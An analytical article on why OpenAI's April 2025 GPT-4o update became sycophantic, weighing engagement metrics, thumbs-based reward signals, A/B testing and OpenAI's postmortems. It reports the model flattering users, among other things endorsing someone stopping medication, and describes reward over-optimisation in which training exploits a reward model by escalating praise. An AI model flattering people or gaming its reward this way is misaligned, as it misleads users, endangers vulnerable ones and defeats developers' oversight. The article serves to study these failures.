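# How far engagement metrics drove the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

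## The April 2025 update and the claims in dispute

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew that version within days because the model praised users and agreed with them to an absurd degree. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

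Everyone agrees that the update was sycophantic, but they disagree about why. Many critics blame "engagement", meaning that OpenAI built or chose the model to keep people using ChatGPT. But the word covers several claims that need different evidence, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

### Release and withdrawal

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already revised its personality and helpfulness several times. The rollout of the version at issue (the "April update" from here on) began on 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April listed better handling of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on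 X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

Many users complained on social media over the weekend. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user who had asked about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius", and by the user's account recommended putting $30,000 into it. Gerken's BBC article, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reported that another user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication with the words "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Both examples come from what users chose to post, so they show how bad an answer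 could get but not how often such answers occurred.

Altman conceded in a post that recent updates had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates the post to Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. Willison compared leaked copies from before and after the change. The old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

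The system prompt at first seemed to be the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on Monday that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025). Willison later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a stopgap while engineers replaced the model. If one badly chosen instruction had caused the flattery, there would be little reason to examine how OpenAI trained the model.

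The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and OpenAI says it took around 24 hours. It returned users to the version released on 27 March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the April update was called HH inside the company and the March version GG. OpenAI published two postmortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was a short explanation published on 29 April, which put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The second, published on 2 May, was much longer.

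### How OpenAI builds and checks an update

A language model is first pre-trained to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. OpenAI says it starts post-training by fine-tuning the model on example answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

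The scores come from many reward signals. One may track whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal carries. In the simplest arrangement, the total score is a weighted sum. Suppose a candid answer earns 9 out of 10 for correctness and 4 for approval, while a flattering answer to the same prompt earns 5 and 9. With a weight of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer wins by 8.0 to 5.8. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 7.4 to 6.0. The order flips once the weight on correctness drops below five ninths. Developers can therefore produce a flattering model unintentionally if they add a signal, or increase the weight of one, without noticing that the other signals had been limiting flattery.

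OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations score the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts before any real user is involved. They cover areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and can only find problems that someone has thought to write prompts for. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt at the time mostly with harm by malicious users. In what the company informally calls a vibe check, experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. They judge it against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

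The last step is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives a small number of users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI lists three kinds of data it uses from these tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns", which it does not specify.

### Approval, return visits and time spent

Approval signals, return rates and time spent measure different things. An approval signal is a user's judgement of a particular answer, given by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing one answer over another. A return rate is the share of users who come back to ChatGPT within a set period, such as a day or a week. Time spent is how long users spend in ChatGPT.

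Return rate, time spent and thumbs ratings don't always move together. Someone who quickly gets a working spreadsheet formula, clicks nothing and comes back the next morning adds to the return rate and almost nothing to the other two. Someone who spends an hour with a model that keeps giving bad answers adds a lot of time and perhaps several thumbs-down. A person who enjoys being called a genius might click thumbs-up and never open the app again.

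OpenAI itself distinguishes between time spent, return visits and users' immediate reactions. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The post treats "whether you liked the answer in the moment" as a separate matter. So a denial that OpenAI maximises time spent, even if fully accepted, does not cover return rates.

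Developers also tend to use the measures at different stages. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it is convenient as a reward signal. Return visits are measured per person and come hours or days later, after many answers, so it is hard to tell which answers brought the person back. Developers could still build a reward signal from return visits, but they more naturally use them to compare whole versions of a model in an A/B test.

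Return rates, time spent and daily user numbers are engagement metrics in the ordinary sense, since they measure how much people use a product. Writers about the April update disagree, mostly without saying so, on whether approval signals are engagement metrics too. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) traced the problem to the thumbs buttons and in the next paragraph reported the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's charge that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement". Nolan's Fortune article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025), called the flattery "likely a result" of optimising for engagement but offered no evidence on what OpenAI had optimised. It also quotes a more specific guess by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which requires approval signals but not return rates. She suggests that flattering answers probably win when users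 compare two side by side but become unbearable when they are everywhere.

### Four claims in one word

There are four separate claims about the role of engagement in the update. The training claim is that OpenAI trained the model on users' approval. The selection claim is that OpenAI chose this version over other candidates partly because of how often users came back. The override claim is that good usage figures outweighed the objections of staff who had tried the model. The growth claim is that the company's goals for user numbers shaped both the training and the decision to release.

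Each of these could be true with the other three false.

The training claim could be true even of a laboratory with no commercial interest. Such a laboratory might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its reward signals because a thumbs-down usually marks a bad answer. It could then choose among its candidate models by test scores and release the top scorer with every tester satisfied. The model might still be sycophantic, for the reason the weighted sum shows. OpenAI has said that it added a thumbs-based reward signal to this update, so the open question for this claim is how much of the flattery that signal produced.

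The selection claim could be true even if the model was never trained on user approval. Engineers who vary the data and the training recipe will produce candidates that differ in many ways, including how much they flatter. If flattered users come back more often, an A/B test that compares return rates will favour the more flattering candidate, even if no reward signal encouraged flattery. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues more generally that choosing updates by A/B test optimises a model for keeping its users, whatever the developers intend.

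One such choice has a limited effect. If five candidates' return rates are normally distributed, the best of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If flattery and return rate correlate at 0.5, the winner will on average be a little under 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average of the five, which is a small increase. For the winner to be wildly sycophantic, training must already have produced wildly sycophantic candidates, or the company must have repeated the choice over many updates, each building on the last. So the selection claim, even if wholly true, probably cannot account for the April update's behaviour by itself, though it could well explain why OpenAI released this candidate and not a milder one.

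The override claim is true only if somebody objected to the update and somebody else decided against them because of the numbers. Those numbers need not include return rates, since good results on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices would be enough. The claim could also be true if the training had nothing to do with users. A company could train on approval and select on return rates without overriding anyone, if its testers noticed nothing. Because the claim is about a particular decision in April 2025, the evidence for it has to come from people who took part or from records of what they said.

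The growth claim is the broadest and the hardest to establish. Growth goals might lead managers to ask for a warmer personality, which engineers then supply through hand-written example answers, even if the reward includes no thumbs ratings, the A/B test does not measure return rates and no staff object. It is just as possible for a company to set ambitious goals for user numbers and pursue them through pricing and new features while the people who train the model work to other standards. A target in a memo is evidence that the company wanted growth, but connecting the target to the model's behaviour requires further evidence, such as testimony that it changed a reward signal or a launch decision. If return visits are read as a sign of usefulness, as OpenAI reads them, the selection claim could be true and the growth claim false.

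Retellings quickly blur these distinctions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report separately that return rates had become an important yardstick by April 2025 and that OpenAI's teams afterwards blamed the update's sycophancy on the weight given in training to exchanges that users liked. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the same investigation by saying that OpenAI optimised the chatbot "specifically to boost interaction rates", which merges a claim about training with one about how the company judged its product.

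### The missing test

Another explanation, which does not involve engagement, is that the April update was released because OpenAI had no test that would have caught the problem. OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy, although flattery was against its own Model Spec. Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) quotes a blunter version from Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI: "they ran no evals for sycophancy." Such a test was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

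As an account of the release this is a good one, but it leaves the origin of the flattery untouched. A test detects a property that the model already has. Something in the training put it there, and the training claim is one proposal about what that was. The missing test also fits the other claims without strain. With no sycophancy score on the table, the A/B figures had less to compete with, which makes selection by return rate easier. Staff who disliked the model had only their impressions to set against measurements, and that is just the situation in which one would expect numbers to win. As for growth, a company decides which tests to build first, and its priorities may be part of the reason why this one did not exist. (They may also not be. People forget to test for things in organisations of every kind.)

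The explanation also depends on the assumption that a bad score would have stopped the launch, which is far from certain. OpenAI says it had used its evaluations of other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to block releases. It did not promise to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release until after the April update had failed. A sycophancy score in April 2025 might have been one more warning for decision-makers to weigh against an A/B test that looked good.

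## OpenAI's published explanations

Only OpenAI knows exactly how it trained and approved the April update, and the two postmortems are its own account of what went wrong. Because the company had an obvious interest in how they came across, its admissions of error are fairly safe to believe, but its omissions don't mean there was nothing to report.

### The first account: short-term feedback

In the first postmortem, OpenAI said it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel "more intuitive and effective". It said it normally teaches its models to apply the principles in the Model Spec, partly by using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In this update, it said, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

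The diagnosis is only a few sentences long, and OpenAI never defines "short-term feedback". The term probably means thumbs ratings, since OpenAI mentions no other kind of feedback, but it could also cover choices between two answers, or even whether people came back the next day. It is also unclear whether the feedback caused the problem as a reward signal during training or as a measure for evaluating the finished model. The first postmortem therefore supports the claim that OpenAI trained on approval, but leaves open whether OpenAI chose this version because users came back more often.

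The proposed remedy is also vague. OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", without saying how it would measure that. Thumbs-up ratings apply to single responses, so they don't measure satisfaction over months. A company could survey its users or track whether they keep coming back, but tracking return visits would mean using an engagement metric to correct sycophancy.

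OpenAI staff also commented in public that week, and most gave a similar explanation. The exception was Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed the system message and called its replacement an "antidote" in the post that Willison quotes. The new prompt may well have helped, but an instruction not to flatter would reduce flattery whatever had caused it, so the improvement is not evidence that the old prompt was at fault. Despite the retraction, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months later, still listed McLaughlin's remark among the signs of a premature release.

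Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted on X that training on short-term user feedback had inadvertently steered the model towards flattery, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The article also describes a question-and-answer session that Joanne Jang, head of Model Behavior, the OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, held on Reddit within hours of the rollback. Jang said the sycophancy was unintentional. She said attempts to make a model more usable can produce flattery, especially if the team gives too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up responses, and she called this a mistake. She also thought system prompts were too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, so OpenAI was relying more on changes to training.

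Sources disagree about what Jang meant when she said in her session, "We didn't bake in enough nuance." VentureBeat connects the remark to earlier work on reducing hallucinations, which had produced models that hedged compulsively. *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) and Georgetown Law connect it to how OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings. The quotation is therefore poor evidence about what happened in April, but Jang's admission about short-term feedback does not depend on it.

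As reported, none of the three explanations mentioned return visits. This is only weak evidence that return visits played no part, since people were asking about the model's personality, not about how OpenAI compares candidate versions.

### The second account: several changes at once

In the second postmortem, which is far more specific, OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, it typically tests many small training adjustments separately, then combines them into a single model and evaluates that model. The adjustments in the April update included better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

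OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". This implies that some pressure towards flattery existed before April. OpenAI doesn't say where that pressure came from or what the primary signal measured, so an outsider cannot tell why the signal restrained flattery or how much influence it lost.

The new thumbs-based reward was one of the changes in the update. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, but conceded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

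There is less evidence on the other two changes. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz predicts that memory makes flattery more effective, because the model can use stored details about users to tell them what they would like to hear. OpenAI does not explain how fresher data could encourage flattery.

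In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) guesses at how the thumbs signal worked. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that no user has rated. To score them, OpenAI would need a second model, called a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict whether a user would approve of a new answer. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Thumbs ratings apply to single answers, so this reward model would have been unusual, though Lambert sees no reason why it couldn't work.

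A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks has two weaknesses. It learns only from people who click, and Lambert wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up at all. It also only approximates users' judgement, and enough training against it will exploit its errors. If the reward model has learned to associate praise with thumbs-up, the model in training can raise its score by praising more and more, well past the point where real people would click thumbs-down. Lambert thinks OpenAI's signal "likely proved too easy to over-optimize against". This would explain why the April update's flattery was so absurd, which a mild preference for agreeable answers does not explain on its own. It is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't described the signal in that much detail.

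OpenAI could find out fairly directly how much each change contributed by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how sycophantic each version is. The postmortem contains no such comparison. Without one, phrases like "may have played a part" are about as strong as the evidence allows, and nobody outside the company can measure the effect of the thumbs signal.

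### Whether the thumbs signal was new

OpenAI's two postmortems are hard to reconcile on whether training models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new. In the first, OpenAI described this training as part of its ordinary method, but in the second it said the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on those ratings.

Many readers took the second statement to mean that OpenAI had never trained on thumbs ratings in this way before. In a post quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, found it interesting that this was the first time, and Mowshowitz read the statement the same way. Willison (2025) was surprised because OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

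But an "additional" reward signal was not necessarily OpenAI's first use of user feedback. OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings less directly before April, for example to find weak spots or to choose good example answers for the model to imitate, and only then turned them into a separate reward signal. It may also have added the new signal to an older reward based partly on user feedback. Or the first postmortem, which OpenAI published in a hurry, may have been loosely worded. The first explanation seems to me the most natural, because it makes both statements true.

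The distinction matters because the two readings predict different levels of sycophancy before April. If rewards based on approval were new in April, the earlier versions should have been clearly less sycophantic, and comparing the March and April versions would reveal a lot about what the new signal did. If OpenAI had been training on approval for longer, as The Wall Street Journal's later account of the company's use of preference data suggests, flattery should have built up over several updates and become impossible to ignore in April.

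### How harmless changes can add up

In the earlier weighted sum, the flattering answer won once correctness lost enough weight. A second invented example shows how changes that each look harmless can have this effect together. With only two reward signals, the primary signal and user feedback, the total reward for an answer is

total reward = w_p·r_p + w_f·r_f

where r_p and r_f are the answer's scores on the two signals, and w_p and w_f are their weights, which sum to 1. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on feedback. A flattering answer to the same prompt scores 0.5 and 0.9. Their totals depend on the weight given to feedback:

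| Weight on feedback (w_f) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer wins once w_f exceeds 0.375. Suppose feedback starts with a weight of 0.20, and engineers are considering two changes that would each add 0.10. If they test the changes separately, each brings the weight to 0.30, so the candid answer still wins and both changes pass. Together, the changes bring the weight to 0.40, and the flattering answer wins. Testing each adjustment alone, as OpenAI says it does, would not reveal the combined effect. The margin at 0.40 is tiny, but training repeats such comparisons over a great many prompts and pushes the model in the same direction each time.

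The primary signal can also lose influence without any change in the weights, because the result also depends on the gap between the two answers on each signal. In the example, the candid answer leads by 0.3 on the primary signal and trails by 0.5 on feedback, so the tipping point is 0.3 divided by the sum of the two gaps, or 0.375. Suppose the engineers bring in fresher data with more personal conversations, where it is harder to say which answer is correct, and the candid answer's lead on the primary signal shrinks to 0.1. The tipping point falls to 0.1 divided by 0.6, or about 0.17, and the original feedback weight of 0.20 is now enough for the flattering answer to win. Fresher data could have contributed in this way, though OpenAI has not said that this happened.

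OpenAI's explanation of the training relies only on approval signals, not on return rates or time spent. It is an engagement explanation only if a thumbs-up counts as engagement.

### The checks before launch

OpenAI then reviewed the finished model. OpenAI describes each stage of the review in its second postmortem and admits that the process failed to catch the problem.

The offline evaluations "generally looked good", including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI later judged that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. At the time, it was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and users relying on them emotionally, but it had not yet made that research part of its process for approving releases.

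The expert testers were less happy. OpenAI says nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy during hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. Some testers were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Flattery is largely a matter of tone, so testers who disliked the new tone may have been reacting to the sycophancy without using the word. Employees later gave The New York Times an account of the warnings that contradicts OpenAI's.

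The safety evaluations mostly tested for problems other than sycophancy, though they covered answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI reserves red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for its most advanced models and for risky new products. It expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so the update probably didn't go through red teaming, though OpenAI doesn't say.

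The small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI admits that the test "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. The problem was probably worse than missing detail, because OpenAI judged the test partly by thumbs ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. A good result on that measure would show that the training had worked, but not whether it had been a good idea. Choices between two answers shown side by side have much the same weakness, because they also record what people like at the moment of reading. Of the A/B measures OpenAI listed, only "usage patterns" did not consist of users' verdicts on particular answers.

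OpenAI's numbers were good, but its testers were uneasy about the update. The company considered holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It has since called this the wrong decision.

That comes close to admitting that OpenAI gave good figures more weight than its staff's objections. Franzen reads it this way and asks why a company would have expert testers if it won't give their judgement more weight than the crowd's. Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good, and says researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a feeling that something is off. I think both are right. By OpenAI's own account, it put the numbers ahead of the testers' concerns, but those concerns were vague,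 and OpenAI does not say that anyone warned of sycophancy and was ignored.

The admission doesn't establish that the numbers were engagement metrics. "Positive signals from the users" might mean return rates, thumbs ratings or both. Lambert writes that OpenAI's A/B tests measure "engagement time", but that is his paraphrase of OpenAI's phrase "usage patterns", which could equally mean how often people come back or how many messages they send.

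### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI has not said which usage patterns it looked at, whether they favoured the April update, or by how much. The phrase "positive signals" could describe a small effect or a large one, and a large A/B test can detect very small differences. In a hypothetical test with 100,000 people per version, about half of whom came back the next day, a difference of half a percentage point would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. (OpenAI hasn't published the size of its test.) An increase that small would probably not have decided the launch, but an increase of five points would have given managers a strong commercial reason to go ahead.

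OpenAI also hasn't said who made the decision. The postmortem uses "we" throughout. Franzen asked Altman on X why the company had overruled its testers, and had received no reply when the article came out. Georgetown Law's open questions include what the approval process was, who authorised the release, what scores the update received and what threshold it had to meet. These gaps make it difficult to judge whether OpenAI's growth goals played a part, because a product manager with a target for daily users and a researcher with a table of test scores might make the same decision for different reasons.

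OpenAI's response after the launch is some evidence against the view that engagement metrics drove the update. The company says it spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals", including user feedback, and decided by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It then withdrew the update, whatever the usage figures were. This shows that there were limits to what OpenAI would accept for the sake of usage, but little more, because the public complaints had by then given it a separate reason to act.

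### The promised changes

In the second postmortem, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and listed six further improvements:

- Approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block it, even when the A/B results look good.
- In some cases, add an "alpha" phase in which users can volunteer to try a model before its release.
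- Give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- Improve the offline evaluations and the A/B tests.
- Build better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even small updates, and explain their known limitations.

In its earlier post, OpenAI had also promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let users choose from several default personalities and give feedback that would change the model's behaviour in real time.

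The first item on the list directly addresses what went wrong at launch. If OpenAI keeps to it, uneasy testers could stop a release even if its metrics are good. Mowshowitz was "pretty stunned" that this had not already been the rule. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he goes further and argues that if the testers collectively say something is off, the company should have to persuade them before it can launch.

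The list contains much less on training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward signal or to leave usage patterns out of its A/B tests. Several of the remedies would bring in more user approval, since volunteers in an alpha phase are likely to be enthusiasts and users who can adjust the model in real time can ask for flattery. It is also unclear whether OpenAI carried out the changes. Georgetown Law noted at the end of July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

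### Return visits as a sign of usefulness

In August 2025, OpenAI returned to the subject in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, the post that treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. It said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also said it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave "having done what [they] came for".

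The August post is only indirect evidence about the April update, because it came more than three months later and describes OpenAI's practice in the present tense. But OpenAI had already said that its A/B tests covered usage patterns, and return visits are the usage measure it named in the post. Return rates were therefore probably among the figures available to OpenAI when it approved the update.

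OpenAI mainly argues that its interests coincide with its users' interests. If ChatGPT really helps people, they will want more from it and will "subscribe for the long haul". The argument has some merit, because subscribers pay a fixed price and more use raises computing costs. OpenAI therefore has less reason than a company funded by advertising to keep people in the app for hours, but this also means it gives up little by disclaiming time spent as a measure. The measure it kept, whether people come back, matters most to its revenue because a subscription business depends on it. Lambert notes that ChatGPT's extensive use is its biggest advantage, which OpenAI has to protect.

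Return rates are also weaker evidence of usefulness when OpenAI uses them to compare two versions of a model. People probably come back to ChatGPT mostly because it is useful, but two successive versions of GPT-4o can do nearly the same things. The more alike they are in ability, the more likely it is that any difference in return rates comes from something else, such as how pleasant they are to talk to. A higher return rate is therefore weakest as evidence of usefulness when an update is aimed at personality.

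Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users return to the old version within a week, and 620 of 1,000 return to the new one. The extra 20 may have got better help, or they may have enjoyed the praise. The new version may also have lost 30 people who found it annoying and gained 50 who liked being flattered. The return rate is the same in every case. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would need to know whether people had done what they came to do. OpenAI says it cares more about this measure but does not explain how to obtain it.

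Return rates could be a better measure than thumbs ratings, because people may enjoy flattery once and get sick of it after a week. A flattering model would then get good thumbs ratings but a low return rate. This is a good argument for tracking return rates over months, but a much weaker one for relying on them in a test before launch. OpenAI hasn't said how long its A/B test ran, but if it compared the April update with the March version, it lasted at most four weeks, the time between the two releases.

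The defence also assumes that badly served users will leave, but some won't. In the same post, OpenAI admits that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of "delusion or emotional dependency". A person who depends emotionally on a chatbot comes back every day, and the return rate doesn't distinguish them from someone who finds it useful. OpenAI's new break reminders do little about this because they appear during long sessions. Someone who has ten short conversations a day with a sycophantic chatbot might never see one.

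## Outside critics and former OpenAI staff

The critics who responded to OpenAI's two postmortems had little evidence besides those accounts, the GPT-4o answers that users had posted, and their own knowledge of how AI companies train and test models. They therefore mostly disagree about what to infer from the same facts. Several had worked at OpenAI, but that gives their views extra weight only where they could have seen something that other critics could not.

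### The charge of optimising for engagement

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the charge most bluntly. His analysis of the second postmortem relies on public statements, though Semafor's line that he had "reported" that OpenAI is "optimizing for engagement" sounds like news from inside the company. He argues about methods, and expects sycophancy whenever a company steers a model by user feedback, including A/B tests and thumbs ratings. He adds that these methods will go wrong wherever the best outcome for the median user is far from the best outcome on average.

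Suppose, for example, that a warmer model makes 99 out of 100 users one point happier and encourages the remaining user in a delusion, leaving that user 200 points worse off. The median user gains a point, and users might vote 99 to 1 for the warmer model, but the average effect is a loss of about one point per user. Thumbs ratings are much like that vote, because they record whether each user approves, but not how much the model helps or harms that user. Return rates may be even more misleading if the deluded user keeps coming back, since each return would count in the warmer model's favor.

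This is a good argument against relying on either measure, but it conflates approval with return visits. If only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the harm, "engagement" is an imprecise word for what OpenAI optimised.

Mowshowitz also puts less weight on motive than the quotation suggests. He thinks serious mistakes in testing and training probably caused the problem directly, and he considers this good news because OpenAI can fix mistakes. He argues that sycophancy was making ChatGPT less useful, which gives the company a strong commercial reason to remove it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that flattery is good for business, unless it sells only in smaller amounts.

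The blogger Sean Goedecke thinks engagement incentives encourage flattery, and he compares a flattering model to the feeds of TikTok and Instagram. He expects those incentives to outlast the rollback. He argues that the April version drew a backlash because its flattery was too heavy-handed to be convincing, at least to jaded engineers. If he is right, an engagement motive explains a long drift towards warmth better than it explains the April update. That update looks more like an overshoot, since a company skilled at keeping users would have released something subtler.

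The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, concludes that the episode was "partly intentional and partly not", in that OpenAI meant to flatter users without their noticing but did it clumsily. It also repeats a hypothesis from a commentator called Near that OpenAI had spent months trying to win the market for AI companions by making ChatGPT more like Character.AI, an entertainment chatbot that teenagers use very heavily. This is a version of the growth claim. A resemblance between the two products and a motive for copying may suggest such a plan, but showing that it existed takes a document or a witness.

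*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* gives a more careful version, saying that the main metrics in such tests are "likely" to be retention and engagement. It argues that helping users achieve their goals is harder for a company to measure, and less directly connected to earnings, than keeping them from switching to a competitor. As a guess about OpenAI, this was partly right, because the company's list of three A/B measures includes usage patterns and two approval signals.

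### Objections to training on approval

Ryan Lowe, who had worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, objects more narrowly to the use of thumbs-up data. He considers it risky to include any because he doesn't think anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. He does not mention return visits or growth, and his objection would apply equally to a charity that trained a chatbot on user ratings.

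OpenAI defends the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal on the ground that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but this defends only the thumbs-down. Lambert also finds the thumbs-down easy to interpret, as a sign of frustration, but he is suspicious of the thumbs-up, which he connects with "engagement bait-y behaviors". In making that connection, he treats approval and engagement as the same thing.

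If OpenAI dropped the thumbs-up and kept the thumbs-down, the pressure to flatter would probably remain, because people also click thumbs-down on unwelcome answers. If a user insists that a faulty proof is correct, the model can avoid the bad rating by explaining the error better or by agreeing, and agreeing is easier.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in August 2024, wrote in a post quoted by Lambert that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially when that person is the user. A user asking about their own business plan may have savings in it, whereas someone hired to rate the answer has no stake in the plan. In ChatGPT, both thumbs ratings and choices between two answers come from the person who asked. So on Schulman's account, OpenAI could reduce flattery and still train on human judgement by having someone else rate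 the answers. His explanation does not require the company to want more usage.

Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, would forbid all reward signals from users because reinforcement learning looks for shortcuts to a high score. He thinks a model that games a mathematics test does little harm by producing answers that are technically correct but don't hold up, whereas one that games "user metrics" learns to manipulate people. His warning applies to both thumbs ratings and return rates, since both depend on what happens in a user's head, so it doesn't help determine which of them shaped the April update.

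### Failures of testing and judgement

Other critics think the company mainly failed to measure the right things. Willison compared the second postmortem to a good report on a service outage, in which engineers reconstruct what broke and list the repairs. He thought the "biggest miss" was that OpenAI let its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. He made no claim about motive. This is a natural reading of OpenAI's account, which describes the review step by step. But engineers writing an outage report take the purpose of the service for granted, so this reading leaves aside whether OpenAI should have been judging a personality by usage at all.

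Lambert argues that the flattery was unintentional. He says a surprising number of well-respected people in the field believe that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He thinks they are attributing to malice "what was a simple training (and evaluation, so, tooling) error". He accepts that competition creates pressure to retain users, but he has talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI laboratories and reports that retention "isn't remotely on their radar". They have more immediate problems, such as how permissive a model should be on sensitive topics.

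Lambert's conversations provide evidence from practitioners, which most of the commentary lacks. However, the evidence is second-hand, comes from unnamed sources, and covers the industry in general. More importantly, it concerns the people who train models, who may not be the people who choose between the finished candidates. It therefore counts against the idea that trainers set out to keep people hooked, but is almost no evidence against the selection claim.

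Lambert also suggests that the April update may have been a far better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the good A/B results were partly deserved. Someone who asked for code may have received better code after a gushing first sentence, and clicked thumbs-up for the code. Lambert says that better personalities bring gains in everyday tasks such as coding, and that these gains are extremely hard to separate from "engagement traps". OpenAI could test his suggestion by splitting its A/B results by type of conversation. If the April update did better only where people talked about themselves and their plans, flattery would be the more likely reason.

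Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, partly blames missing tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", asked what those tests would have shown, and then ran some himself. The day before the rollback, he had told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that it was concerning for a company to deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He pointed out that the Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy.

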